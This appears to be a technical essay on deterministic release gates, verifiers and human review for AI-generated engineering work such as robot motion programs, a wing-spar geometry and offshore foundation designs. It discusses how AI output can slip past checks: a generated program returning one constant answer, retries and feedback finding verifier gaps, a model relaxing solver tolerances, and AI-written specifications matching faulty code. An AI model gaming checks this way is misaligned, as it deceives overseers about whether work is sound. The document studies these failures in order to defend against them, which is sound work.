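The main test used 400 tasks from a public benchmark, in which the system had to pick the right function and fill in its parameters. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. Compilation succeeded for 384 tasks, or 96%. The compiled code gave the same output every time, while calling the model for each transaction was 95% reproducible. Compiling used 9,600 tokens once, compared with 552 tokens per direct call, so it broke even on tokens after about 17 transactions. The median response time fell from about two seconds to 4.5 milliseconds.

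All 16 programs that failed had passed the syntax check and run without errors, but they returned wrong values. Only the comparison with known answers caught them. Trooskens and colleagues report 100% reliability for the code that was deployed, but this is largely because the comparison had already removed code with wrong answers. A new robot program usually has no list of known answers, so a trial run of the cell without errors proves little.

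The security scan also missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable code samples, though it raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. None of the four stages is an approval by a named person, so compiled code still needs that approval before it becomes a controlled input.

Trooskens and colleagues let the finished program call a model at run time when a step requires understanding messy text. Engineers fix the prompt template, the answer format and the condition that triggers the call in advance. In the paper's test on 5,680 scanned invoices, fixed text patterns alone extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. Adding model calls raised this to 80.0%, the same as using the model directly. Although the steps around the model were deterministic, about one key field in five was still wrong.

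A medical example in the same paper shows how such an error can affect a decision. A model reads a patient's chart and fills in four values, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Fixed code then approves or denies a drug. If the blood-sugar value is implausible, the code sends the case to a person. But no range check can catch a wrong "yes" on the diagnosis, and a single "yes" is enough for approval. The resulting decision is wrong even though anyone can trace it to a line of code. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the format does not detect invented content, and they did not measure how these answers drift over time.

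In the robot cell, a frozen program might query a vision model before each move to check whether the table is clear. The program is a controlled input, but each result from the model is a new AI output that nobody has reviewed. The engineers would have to treat every result as a new candidate with its own gate and fallback, or replace the model with a sensor.

### Deciding field by field

A single document often mixes facts that software could copy with judgements that only a model or a person can make. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. At first, one prompt produced the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, so all of them would have passed a simple structure check, but none had actual content in every required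 section.

The team listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the input. Over half of the values did, including timestamps and the severity an operator had assigned. The resulting field registry marks each field "deterministic" if software must copy it or "llm_required" if the model must supply it. Software builds each record from the source log, then adds only the "llm_required" fields from the model. If the model returns its own value for a deterministic field, the software keeps the source value and logs the attempt.

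With this design, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures were all for shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, and the software had left those sections empty. A reader could not tell whether the operator had logged nothing or the section had been lost. The team changed the software to state what it had checked and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 100%.

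That figure comes from 15 synthetic logs and measures whether the required content is present, not whether it is accurate. No subject expert had confirmed which fields belonged on which side. The model still decides which section each log entry belongs to. In Microsoft's published sample code, the software copies only the entries that the model has assigned to a section. If the model left an entry out, that part of the summary would be missing it, even though every copied field would match its source.

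The method suits the housing program well because the speed limit, the zone boundary, the table's coordinates and the number of housings are all in approved files. Software should insert these values, while the model can supply the order of the moves and the stacking pattern. If the model's draft gives the speed limit as 350, the finished program will still contain the approved value of 250, and the log will show the discrepancy. The engineer can then concentrate on the fields that the model inferred. However, software will also copy any errors in the approved files, so a wrong boundary will appear in every program.

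### What "reviewed" has to mean

A "reviewed" stamp on a program might mean that an engineer simulated every move, read the code, or only opened the file. Tan tested what such a label meant by auditing the records of 22 items from an earlier run of the wing-spar analysis, in April 2026, against the framework, counting only the evidence that survived. None of the 22 met all the framework's conditions. Checks presented in the original record as formal or statistical verification were human judgements that nobody had written down. Tan notes that an incomplete record does not mean the engineering was wrong. The forces in the original solver run balanced almost perfectly, but the record cited no evidence that the solver was valid for the job.

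Where a person accepts an AI draft, which is regime C (adjudicate), Tan requires the record to contain:

- the person's identity and authority;
- the act of acceptance itself;
- the AI origin of everything that contributed;
- the reasons for the decision and the evidence the person consulted.

Below is a complete record for the robot cell. Its details are illustrative, and the hashes are shortened from 64 characters each.

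| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | AR-0417, version 1, robot cell 4 |
| Deliverable | Motion program: move twelve housings to the inspection table and stack them in two rows |
| File | stack12.prg, SHA-256 7c1e…b90f |
| AI origin | Model M, version 5.5 requested; no confirmation from the interface of the version that ran. Default temperature, no seed. Generated 5 October 2026, 09:12 |
| Prompt and context | Prompt P-88, SHA-256 04da…61c3; cell layout, revision F; housing drawing, revision C |
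| Earlier candidates | One. Rejection by M. Keller: housing at 1.6 m beside the technician's position |
| Edits since generation | None |
| Structure check | Pass: file complete, all sections present, units in millimetres and seconds |
| Speed gate | Pass: speed rule version 3, checker version 2.1; highest tool speed in the zone 210 mm/s |
| Scope of human review | Cell requirement version 5: height of the housings, grip, stability of the stack, speed outside the zone |
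| Evidence consulted | Simulation of all twelve moves; plot of housing height along the path; gripper data sheet |
| Findings | Housings stay below 0.9 m wherever the technician can stand; highest speed outside the zone 600 mm/s, within the cell's limit of 800 |
| Outside this review | Recovery after a dropped housing. Until a separate review is complete, the robot stops and an operator clears the cell |
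| Decision and reason | Acceptance without changes. The lower path removes the hazard in the first candidate, and the simulation shows no new one |
| Approver and authority | M. Keller, safety engineer; authority to release programs for cell 4 from the site manager, valid until 31 December 2026 |
| Signature | 5 October 2026, 14:40, covering this record and the file's hash |
| Events that reopen the approval | Any change to the file, gripper, housing, table position, cell requirement or speed rule |
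| Fallback | A programmer writes the motion by hand |

Two of these entries record information that a signature alone would not. The scope of the human review includes speed outside the marked zone, which the checker does not check. The entry on dropped housings keeps later readers from assuming that Keller considered everything.

The record shows that Keller had the authority to release this exact file and did so on this evidence, but not that Keller was right. If the simulation used the wrong height for the technician's platform, every entry could be accurate and the housings could still pass at face level. Tan's guarantee therefore covers only authorized release. The record is useful mainly afterwards, when an investigator can open the same file, repeat the same simulation and find the mistake.

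### How good is the reviewer?

People are likely to miss errors in AI-written work, both because of automation bias and because the work itself is hard to check. The 16 faulty programs in the test by Trooskens and colleagues ran cleanly, so a reviewer would have had to notice wrong values in code that seemed to work. The generated code also had an average cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, of 23.8, compared with 8 for human-written code. A reviewer trying to follow every path would therefore have about three times as many to check.

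Careful review also takes time that the AI was supposed to save. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) cites a randomized trial by the research organization METR in which experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, took longer with AI assistance than without it. The researchers attributed this partly to the effort of reviewing and correcting the suggestions. The trial used tools from early 2025 and measured time, not missed errors. Still, a manager who has planned around the AI's speed will probably push to shorten the review first.

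A site can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in some drafts, provided that nobody can release those drafts by accident. Suppose the cell's engineers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. If one ordinary draft in ten has a serious error, and the reviewers accept every sound draft, about 3% of the accepted programs will still have a serious error (0.03 ÷ 0.93). Twenty planted errors are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also look harder than usual.

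A clean history is weaker evidence than it seems. Tan gives a standard formula for statistical gates that works equally well for people. If an audit of k independently chosen, accepted items finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

With no known errors in 30 accepted programs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 9.5%. To support a claim of 1% or less, the site would need 299 accepted programs in a row without an error, and the audit would have to find every error the reviewers missed.

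## How a deterministic release gate decides

A site can only estimate a human reviewer's reliability from a sample of past decisions. With a deterministic gate, engineers can make a claim about every candidate it admits, but only if they define the gate precisely and have evidence that it works as defined.

### What the gate guarantees

Tan builds a gate from a formalization Ŝ, a verifier V, a time limit and a fallback F. In the robot cell, Ŝ is the speed rule as the engineers wrote it, and V is the program that checks it. V takes an input i, such as the cell layout with its marked zone, and a candidate o, such as an AI-drafted motion program, and returns "accept" or "reject". V is sound if, for every valid input and every candidate,

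V(i, o) = accept ⇒ Ŝ(i, o) holds.

The gate admits a candidate only if V accepts it, so everything it admits satisfies the formalization. The next step then receives

released output = o if the gate admits o, and F(i) otherwise.

The gate needs a time limit because a check might never finish. If time runs out, the gate does not admit the candidate. F(i) may be empty, for instance when no programmer is free until Monday. Rejecting a candidate does not make the fallback's result correct, so a program written by hand should go through the speed checker too.

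Even a rule as simple as a speed limit takes some care to check soundly. Suppose the checker samples the tool speed every 10 milliseconds and compares the highest sample with the limit of 250 mm/s. This checker is not sound, because the tool could briefly exceed the limit between two samples. If the tool can't accelerate faster than 2,000 mm/s², its speed between two samples can exceed the higher one by at most 10 mm/s (2,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2). Adding 10 mm/s to the highest sample before the comparison makes the checker sound, but it will then reject a program that runs steadily at 245 mm/s, which is within the limit.

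Tan accepts that a sound verifier may reject correct work, which wastes time but does not weaken the guarantee. The loss can be large. In İşcan's test, the gate could derive both required facts from the original text in only 13 of 96 tasks that had an answer, and most of its 83 releases came after a simulated user supplied a missing fact. A gate that rejects everything is still sound, so Tan asks teams to report how often theirs accepts. The owner of the cell may want to drop the 10 mm/s margin to stop losing good programs, but that would make the checker unsound again.

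The definition does not require a good generator. Suppose one model writes programs that obey the speed rule 90% of the time, another does so 10% of the time, and each writes 1,000 drafts. If the checker is sound and accepts every compliant draft, the gate admits 900 drafts from the better model and 100 from the worse one. All the admitted drafts obey the rule, so the worse model only wastes more time.

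This holds only because the checker is sound. If the checker has a flaw, the generator's reliability matters again. For example, if it wrongly accepts 1% of non-compliant drafts, one of the 901 accepted drafts from the better model is non-compliant (0.1%), compared with nine of the 109 from the worse one (8.3%).

Tan also works out when a gated process does better than the one it replaces. Assume that the verifier is sound, that the formalization captures the whole requirement, and that the fallback does as well on rejected jobs as the old process would have done. The share of jobs done correctly then rises by

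P(E) × q,

where P(E) is the share of jobs in which the gate admits the AI's candidate and q is the old process's error rate on those same jobs. If the gate admits 70% of the programs, and programmers would have got 4% of those wrong, the gain is 2.8 percentage points. It can't be negative, whatever the model's quality. If the gate admits only easy jobs, though, q will be small and so will the gain. The assumption about the fallback can also fail, because a programmer who has seen the rejected draft may repeat its mistakes.

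Engineers can sometimes prove that a verifier is sound, in which case it does not matter who wrote it. Otherwise they rely on tests, reviews and operating experience. This evidence is stronger when different people develop the generator and the verifier, but Tan does not require this for the guarantee.

### When a check cannot give an answer

A checker can also report a pass without having checked anything. If the file with the zone boundary fails to load, a carelessly written checker finds no part of the path inside the zone and therefore reports no violations. A gate that fails closed accepts a candidate only if the check has completed and succeeded, while a gate that fails open treats a missing result as a pass.

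*Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) examined this problem in AI-generated plans for verifying chip designs. It found a large gap between output that had the right structure and output that the production verifier could use. It recommends counting a plan as evidence only after the exact saved file, not an earlier version in memory, has passed. Likewise, if the robot cell's editor rounds coordinates when it saves a program, a check made before saving covers a different program from the saved one.

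*AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a system that records a working AI agent, looks for steps where the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, and tries to replace those steps with ordinary programs. Each replacement must reproduce the recorded answers under a contract that sets the acceptance thresholds in advance. Every check returns PASS, FAIL or, if the system cannot measure it, INCONCLUSIVE. Both FAIL and INCONCLUSIVE block release.

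Both verdicts have the same effect on release, but they call for different fixes. If a program fails the speed check, somebody has to change the program. If the zone file is missing, somebody has to restore the file. If the gate reported the missing file as a failure too, the AI would try to repair a program that might have nothing wrong with it.

Two of AUTO's refusals show how the gate treats weak candidates. The agent had extracted fields from text with complete consistency, which made the task look ideal for replacement, but most of the system's program-writing methods could not produce the structured objects it required. A language model then proposed a program that returned the same answer for every input. The checker ran it on the recorded inputs, found a mismatch and rejected it. The gate also refused to replace the agent's assignment of priorities to messages. The agent had given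 the same answer each time in 92.5% of the recorded steps, but the contract required exact agreement, and three groups of identical inputs had conflicting recorded answers.

### A language model as judge

Exact comparison works badly for free text because two summaries can mean the same thing in different words. Jaber and Jaber therefore let a language model judge whether a differing summary is equivalent to the recorded one. The contract's threshold then determines whether enough summaries match. Without a judge, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

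The comparison with the threshold is still deterministic, but the number being compared now depends on a model's judgments. In a run with 20 support tickets, 17 summaries (85%) matched, and the threshold was 16 (80%). If the judge model had rejected two of those 17, the same program would have failed. A larger run with 40 tickets did fail, with 17 matches. Jaber and Jaber acknowledge that judged results are "reproducible only up to the judge model". Even the same model may answer differently on a rerun, so this part of AUTO is not a deterministic gate.

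*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes gates that include 188 machine-checkable rules and use no language model to reach a verdict. In an optional review that is not a gate, three models from different vendors check the code against its specification, and a fourth settles their disagreements. The paper acknowledges that its fixed rules cannot fully determine whether code reflects the specification's intent, so such a review may be useful. The owner of the robot cell could use a model judge in the same way and apply the one-way rule to it, so that the judge can add a hold but cannot waive any requirement.

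### Inputs the gate never covered

Tan's guarantee applies only to valid inputs, and AUTO shows what can happen outside them. After a replacement program has passed the gate, a guard compares each new input with the recorded ones. If the input is similar enough, the program answers it; otherwise the system calls a language model. Jaber and Jaber tested this on a stream of 300 support tickets whose categories changed three times. With a loose guard, the program answered 272 tickets, and 133 of those answers (48.9%) did not match the intended category, with no error signalled. A typical mistake was to label a security problem as an ordinary bug. Tightening the guard reduced the mismatch rate to 28.4%.

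The guard doesn't explain all of this. Jaber and Jaber's preferred configuration uses the tighter guard and falls back to the original agent, yet 53.8% of the program's answers still differed from the intended categories. The agent used only three of the six categories, and the program had copied it faithfully. Even so, the first result is a good reason to check inputs as strictly as candidates.

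### The wing-spar study

Tan tried such a gate on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main load-carrying beam in a wing. The part was a tapered aluminium segment 2.4 metres long, with three stiffeners and four holes to save weight. Only one of the analysis's 17 units used the gate. In that unit, an AI wrote a program that generated the segment's geometry in computer-aided design (CAD) software.

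The formalization had 17 clauses. The gate first ran the AI's program, which had to finish within 120 seconds and produce exactly one geometry file. It then opened that file in a fresh process and ran 23 checks on it, covering the declared units, the number and type of surfaces, the positions of holes and stiffeners, the areas and the overall size. Coordinates had to be correct to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

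Before the study, Tan tested the gate on 32 cases. Seven were for the record only and had no expected verdict. Of the other 25, the gate should admit four and reject 18, and in the remaining three the program should fail to produce a usable result. Of the 18 to be rejected, 15 had deliberate faults in the geometry, and three tried to do something forbidden, such as using the network. All 25 verdicts were as expected. The table lists some of the faulty geometries.

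| Deliberate fault | Checks that failed |
|---|---|
| One hole 1 mm too far along the spar | Hole geometry |
| One hole with a radius of 59 mm instead of 60 mm | Hole geometry, areas |
| One stiffener on the wrong side | Stiffener geometry |
| A kink in the flange edge, with its end points unchanged | Flange outline, areas |
| Correct overall dimensions printed by the program, but one hole moved | Hole geometry |
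| Geometry in metres exported as millimetres | Units, areas, overall size, all geometry checks |

The fifth case is particularly useful because it tests whether the gate measures the geometry itself or relies on what the program prints about it. The smallest dimensional faults were 1 mm, a thousand times the tolerance, so the suite provides little evidence about whether the gate catches errors of a few thousandths of a millimetre. There were also only 18 cases. Even if they had been a random sample of possible faults, a clean result would be consistent with a false-acceptance rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence. Tan supplemented the suite with 19 tests of the gate's logic and a personal review of its code, and describes all this as engineering evidence, not proof.

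The AI's program ran in 39 seconds, passed all 23 checks and was admitted at the first attempt. Tan separately judged whether the geometry suited the analysis, which the checks did not cover, and accepted it with limitations. Conventional programs then meshed the geometry, calculated the stresses and compared the results with the criteria, and no further AI-written artefact entered the calculations.

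Such a calculation is approximate, and smaller elements usually make it more accurate. Tan therefore ran it on three meshes and measured the change between the two finest:

change = |fine − medium| ÷ |fine|

A stress result counted as converged if the change was at most 5%; for displacements and buckling, the limit was 1%. These are the main results under the largest upward load:

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Converged? |
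|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress (MPa) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | No |
| Stiffener stress (MPa) | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | No |
| Web stress (MPa) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | Yes |

The aluminium in the flange could take 469 MPa, and the highest of these stresses was 53% of that limit. A program that compared only the two numbers would have passed the spar. Tan's rule also required a converged value, so the evaluating program returned NOT_CONVERGED for all four stress criteria, and they went to engineering judgement. Buckling passed because its result had converged and was well above the required factor of 1.5.

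This caution is reasonable because the flange stress rose by a factor of 1.35 from one mesh to the next, and at that rate would exceed the limit after three more refinements. There is evidence against that extrapolation, since the peak was at the corner where the model applied the load, and the stress in the interior of the flange changed by just 0.2%. But Tan calculated the interior figure after the verdicts were in and did not use it to change them. The rule had allowed for a misleading peak at the clamped end of the spar but not at the other end. Tan recorded this as a limitation and left any better rule for a future run, and nobody concluded from the study that the spar was strong enough.

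Tan led the study, approved the criteria and made all the engineering judgements, so no independent person tested any of them. The study covered one AI-written program and one complete run. A single admission gives almost no information about how often the model would succeed, and the fallback was never used. Tan also did not demonstrate that the operating system could isolate the AI's code or repeat the stress calculations, and the project criteria do not replace certification. The study shows that engineers can run such a workflow and need not let a promising number override missing evidence. It does not establish whether another team would get the same benefit, or how much time the workflow would save.

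### Why retries need a limit

If the gate had rejected the AI's program, the AI could have tried again, up to Tan's limit of three attempts in total. For the second and third attempts, it would have received the original prompt and a list of the failed clauses. After three rejections, an engineer would have written the program, which would have had to pass the same gate. If the engineer's program had also failed, the work would have stopped.

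With a perfectly sound verifier, unlimited retries would waste time without adding false releases. The limit matters because nobody had proved that the verifier was sound. Suppose that a flawed checker accepts a bad candidate with probability 0.01, that every candidate is bad, and that each try is independent of the others. The probability of at least one false acceptance in N tries is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^N.

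This gives about 0.03 for three tries, 0.10 for ten and 0.39 for fifty. The checker doesn't get worse with repeated tries, but if a team keeps trying until something passes, each try is another chance for the checker to accept a faulty output. The results of Tan's test suite are compatible with a false-acceptance rate of 1% or considerably higher.

In practice, some candidates will be good, and the loop will often stop at one of those. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this situation. Let a be the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The probability of releasing a correct candidate within N tries is

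(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More tries bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If half the candidates are good and the checker accepts all of them plus 1% of the bad ones, about 1% of releases will be wrong. If only one candidate in a hundred is good, about half of releases will be wrong, however many tries the team allows. Retrying is therefore most dangerous on jobs the AI rarely gets right, where people are also most tempted to retry.

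Two studies outside safety engineering found this pattern in practice. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that a verifier had accepted. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined programming tasks with imperfect tests. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for computation. The models solved the easy tasks early, and the hard ones that remained produced more false passes.

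The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that tries are independent, because AI models tend to repeat their mistakes. Iyengar reports that one model solved mathematical problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it should have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved about a third of them. If an AI keeps submitting the same bad robot program, a deterministic checker will return the same result every time, so fifty tries carry no more risk than one. A checker that misses the error will release the program on the first try.

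Feedback can also raise the risk. A model that is told which clauses failed can change only those features and leave the rest wrong, so its later tries may find a gap in the checker sooner than random tries would. The program with one fixed answer in AUTO was a crude attempt of this kind. So 0.39 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk, but it is a good reason to choose a small number of tries beforehand.

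Attempts also have to be counted per job, not per session. If a robot programmer can reset the count by rewording the prompt after three rejections, the limit has no effect. In Tan's study, the invalid run with the path error did not count as an attempt, which was reasonable because the AI's program never executed.

### When the model steers the solvers

In Tan's workflow, the AI wrote one program and then had no further influence on the calculations. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) describes the AI Engineer, a system that designs floating foundations for offshore wind turbines and gives a language model a much larger role. Conventional solvers calculate stresses, motions and fatigue, but the language model decides which calculation to run next, reads the results and changes the plan when something fails.

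The system's foundation design for a 20-megawatt turbine uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a design that more than 200 researchers and engineers had worked on for two years. Its steel use per megawatt and unit cost are both 8.1% lower than TuQiang's. The China Classification Society, which reviews marine structures, granted the system's design an Approval in Principle, which covers the concept but not the detailed design or construction.

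Yu and colleagues argue that the model cannot override the physical checks. It may call only approved tools, and software validates the form of its instructions before they run. Deterministic solvers check every proposal against fixed limits for strength, tilt and fatigue. When a calculation fails, the system chooses from a predefined set of corrections, and it logs every step so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. The model decides what to calculate next, but so does a human analyst, and nobody rejects an analyst's stress calculation for that reason.

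But a deterministic solver's result still depends on the settings it is given. When a solver does not converge, one of the predefined corrections is to relax its tolerance. The solver then accepts a rougher solution, and does so every time. Tan's rule was that "the threshold is never relaxed". Tan's threshold is for comparing two meshes, while the solver's tolerance applies within one calculation, but both help to determine whether a number is good enough to compare with a limit. Checking the form of an instruction offers little protection here, because a tolerance that is far too loose is still a valid number.

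The same problem could arise in the robot cell. If the AI could change the speed checker's sampling interval from 10 to 500 milliseconds while the margin stayed at 10 mm/s, the checker could miss a fast movement lasting a fifth of a second. The calculations behind the resulting pass would all still be correct.

Yu and colleagues also describe the system's recovery decisions as deterministic, but they concede that the model's random sampling influences its higher-level planning. For regulatory submissions, they recommend running the system with several random seeds and freezing the tools' versions and settings. Comparing runs would show how much the designs vary, but it would not catch a tolerance that was too loose in every run.

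The system stops searching when a design meets all the fixed limits and an automated reviewer scores it at least 85 out of 100. The score is a weighted average of capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, none of which can score below 60. A design with 60 for fatigue life and 100 for everything else would score 94. It could still be safe, because it must also meet the fixed fatigue limit, but the score mainly measures how attractive a design is. Yu and colleagues calibrated the score on 11 real projects, and its rankings agreed fairly well with a separate scoring based on classification rules (a correlation of 0.717).

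Yu and colleagues regard the approval as proof that the threshold predicts what a professional reviewer would decide, but one case cannot support that claim. They submitted only their best design, which scored 91, so nobody knows how the society would have treated a design that scored 85 or 70. The society also asked three rounds of questions, and the team revised the design before the approval. By the formula for clean audits, one success out of one leaves room for a failure rate of up to 95%. This matters because Yu and colleagues want the system to screen thousands of candidates with the internal score alone, and the more candidates it screens, the more likely it is to select one that scores well only because the score is flawed.

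Deterministic solvers are not enough if the model can influence the settings that determine acceptance. If it can't, it affects only which candidate reaches the gate, and the guarantee holds as it would for any other generator. One way to combine the model's search with a deterministic gate is to let the model search freely, save the final design, and repeat every acceptance calculation with meshes, loads and tolerances that engineers fixed beforehand and the model cannot change. If any of those calculations does not converge, the verdict is inconclusive, and the design goes to an engineer.

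## What a passed check does not establish

Even when engineers have fixed every acceptance setting beforehand, a pass from the speed checker means only that the program satisfies the speed rule. It shows that the program meets the site's requirement only if the checker applies the rule as written (soundness) and the rule captures what the site requires (which Tan calls fidelity).

The checker that confused metres with millimetres was unsound, and tests or a proof can expose such a fault. Poor fidelity is harder to spot because the checker does exactly what it was written to do. Fidelity usually can't be proved either, because the requirement is in ordinary language. Tan makes an exception for requirements that are already formal, such as a published data schema, because the checker can then use the requirement itself.

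### From the requirement to the rule

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson argue that a machine that meets its specification satisfies the requirement only in combination with facts about its surroundings. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as a deduction:

environment facts, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the requirement follows from the two items on the left, with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson's example is a lift that must stop level with the floor. The software does not receive the car's exact position, only a signal from a sensor that switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Its specification is therefore to switch off the motor when the sensor switches on. The car then coasts another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below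 the floor, which is close enough. If wear later increases the coasting distance to 12 inches, the car will stop 3.75 inches too high. The software will still meet its specification, but the environment fact that the car coasts 8 inches will no longer be true.

The speed rule in the robot cell depends on similar facts. The site requires that the robot not injure the technician, and the rule is meant to ensure this by limiting the tool speed. Robot programmers usually measure this speed at the tool point, a fixed point between the gripper's fingers. The rule therefore depends on nothing the robot carries moving much faster than that point.

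Suppose the AI's program stops the tool point above the table and turns the wrist by 90 degrees in one second to align a long housing. The far corner of the housing is 300 millimetres from the tool point, so it moves through the zone at about 471 millimetres per second (300 × π/2), nearly twice the limit of 250. The checker computes a tool speed of zero and passes the move. It applies the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't cover the speed of the housing's corner.

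Adding the corners to the rule is easy once somebody notices the problem. Jackson advises stating precisely what each term refers to in the world, because familiar words can make such choices easy to miss. For example, an airline's software needs a definition of "flight" that settles whether a cancelled flight counts as one. Here, asking "the speed of which point?" would probably have exposed the gap.

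### When an AI drafts the rule

Engineers can also ask an AI to translate a requirement into a checkable rule. Tan requires a person to accept the rule, because no computation can determine whether it captures a requirement stated in ordinary language.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a successful proof reveals little about whether the specification matches the requirement. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The paper's test set includes 182 pairs in which a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, does not match its requirement. The code passes verification in all 182, but the test set was designed that way, so this does not measure how often such mismatches occur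 in practice. For a rate, the paper cites Bursuc and colleagues (2025), who read the specifications in their own benchmark and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

The risk grows if the AI has access to the candidate while it drafts the rule. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems, along with the written requirements. The models had to write a specification for each solution and were not told that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. Each model produced a usable, faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

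Most of the other specifications were unusable, wrong or too complex to classify, and no faulty program passed against them. The dangerous cases were the faulty programs that passed: 33 for GPT-5.5, 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 for GPT-5.4-mini. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the specification described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior. Letting the models revise with verifier feedback raised the overall share of faithful specifications only from 25% to 29%. These figures are approximate because the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human analysis. The team had also switched off the models' reasoning modes.

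One precaution is to write and approve the rule before the AI generates any candidate. This works less well in program verification, where the verifier needs details of the code. When the models were given only the requirement and the program's inputs and outputs, 9% of their specifications for correct programs passed, compared with 18% when they were also given the code. A speed rule needs no such details, so the cell's owner has little reason to show the AI a motion program first. But if the same model writes the rule and later the program, it may misread the requirement the same way both times. For example, if it wrongly takes "near the table" to mean within half a metre in both, the rule and the program will agree and the check will pass.

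*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) tested a pipeline on three systems that combine software with physical equipment, with more encouraging results. It reports that the language models captured the core intent of the written specifications and reliably filtered out requirements that the system model could not verify.

AI can also help find unfaithful rules. In the method of Amster and colleagues, one model translates the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. On the Dafny examples, this caught 94.5% of the unfaithful specifications and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones, an average of 93.1%. A single model that saw both the requirement and the specification averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% with the same guidance on what to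 look for. When the translating model could also see the requirement, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points across the four formal languages tested. The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge model, and all the specifications were short.

Human reviewers might benefit from working in the same order, reading the rule first and writing down what it demands before they open the requirement. An AI comparison could support them, subject to the one-way rule.

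### Why approval is not proof

A safety engineer's signature on the speed rule records who adopted it and for what scope, but it does not make the rule more faithful. An AI helped draft the acceptance criteria for the wing-spar study, and Tan approved them before any results existed, but the stress rule still did not account for the misleading peak at one end of the spar.

Tan lists three kinds of evidence that can support an approval: tracing each clause of the requirement to a clause of the rule, running test cases, and having someone independently derive the rule again. Software can check some details, such as whether a threshold matches the table it came from. The rest depends on people who know the machine and its surroundings. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on such knowledge.

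Another useful test is to try to cheat the rule. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, a system that tries to write a trivial program satisfying each specification. In the robot cell, a program that never moves the robot would pass the speed check. It is harmless, but it shows that the rule does not require the robot to move any housings. An engineer who then looked for the most dangerous program that still passes might well find the spinning housing.

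### Requirements that nobody checks

Splitting a requirement between checks and reviewers can leave part of it unchecked, as in the earlier example of speed outside the zone. Tan states the condition for a split to work as

all formalized parts hold AND the remaining part holds ⇒ the whole requirement holds.

Dividing work between checks and reviewers can easily fail when managers tell reviewers to look only at what the checks don't cover, because people then judge a check's scope by its name. Keller's review in the approval record included speed outside the zone, but the gate had already passed "speed" inside the zone, so Keller had no reason to look at speed again.

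| Part of the requirement | Speed gate | Keller's review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tool point inside the zone | Yes | No |
| Speed outside the zone | No | Yes |
| Height of the housings | No | Yes |
| Speed of the housing's corners inside the zone | No | No |

The corner of the housing could still hit the technician even if every entry in Keller's record were accurate. Before the gate existed, an engineer reviewing the whole program might have noticed the fast turn in the simulation. Adding even a sound check can therefore make a release less safe if it leads people to stop looking at something the check does not measure.

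A table like this helps only if engineers start from the hazards rather than the list of checks, and it will still omit anything nobody thought of. The owner could reduce the risk by asking one reviewer to assess the whole program without knowing which parts the gate has checked. This duplicates some work, but it doesn't depend on anyone drawing the boundaries correctly.

### Comparing the gate with the old process

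An imperfect rule may still be an improvement if the process it replaces also made mistakes. Earlier, the gain from a gate was P(E) × q, on the assumption that the checker was sound and the rule captured the whole requirement. Tan's general formula drops both assumptions:

gain ≥ P(E) × [q − η − γ]

The gain is the increase in the share of jobs done correctly. The symbols are:

- P(E), the share of jobs in which the gate admits the AI's candidate;
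- q, the old process's error rate on those same jobs;
- η (eta), the share of admitted candidates that violate the formalization;
- γ (gamma), the share of admitted candidates that satisfy the formalization but fail the real requirement.

As before, Tan assumes that the fallback matches the old process on the rejected jobs, so those jobs cancel out. On the admitted jobs, the old process would have been wrong in a share q, and the new one is wrong in a share of at most η + γ. The formula gives only a lower bound because some candidates that violate the formalization may still meet the requirement, and a checker that is too lenient about an unnecessarily strict rule will admit some of these. Adding their share, ω, inside the brackets turns the bound into an equation.

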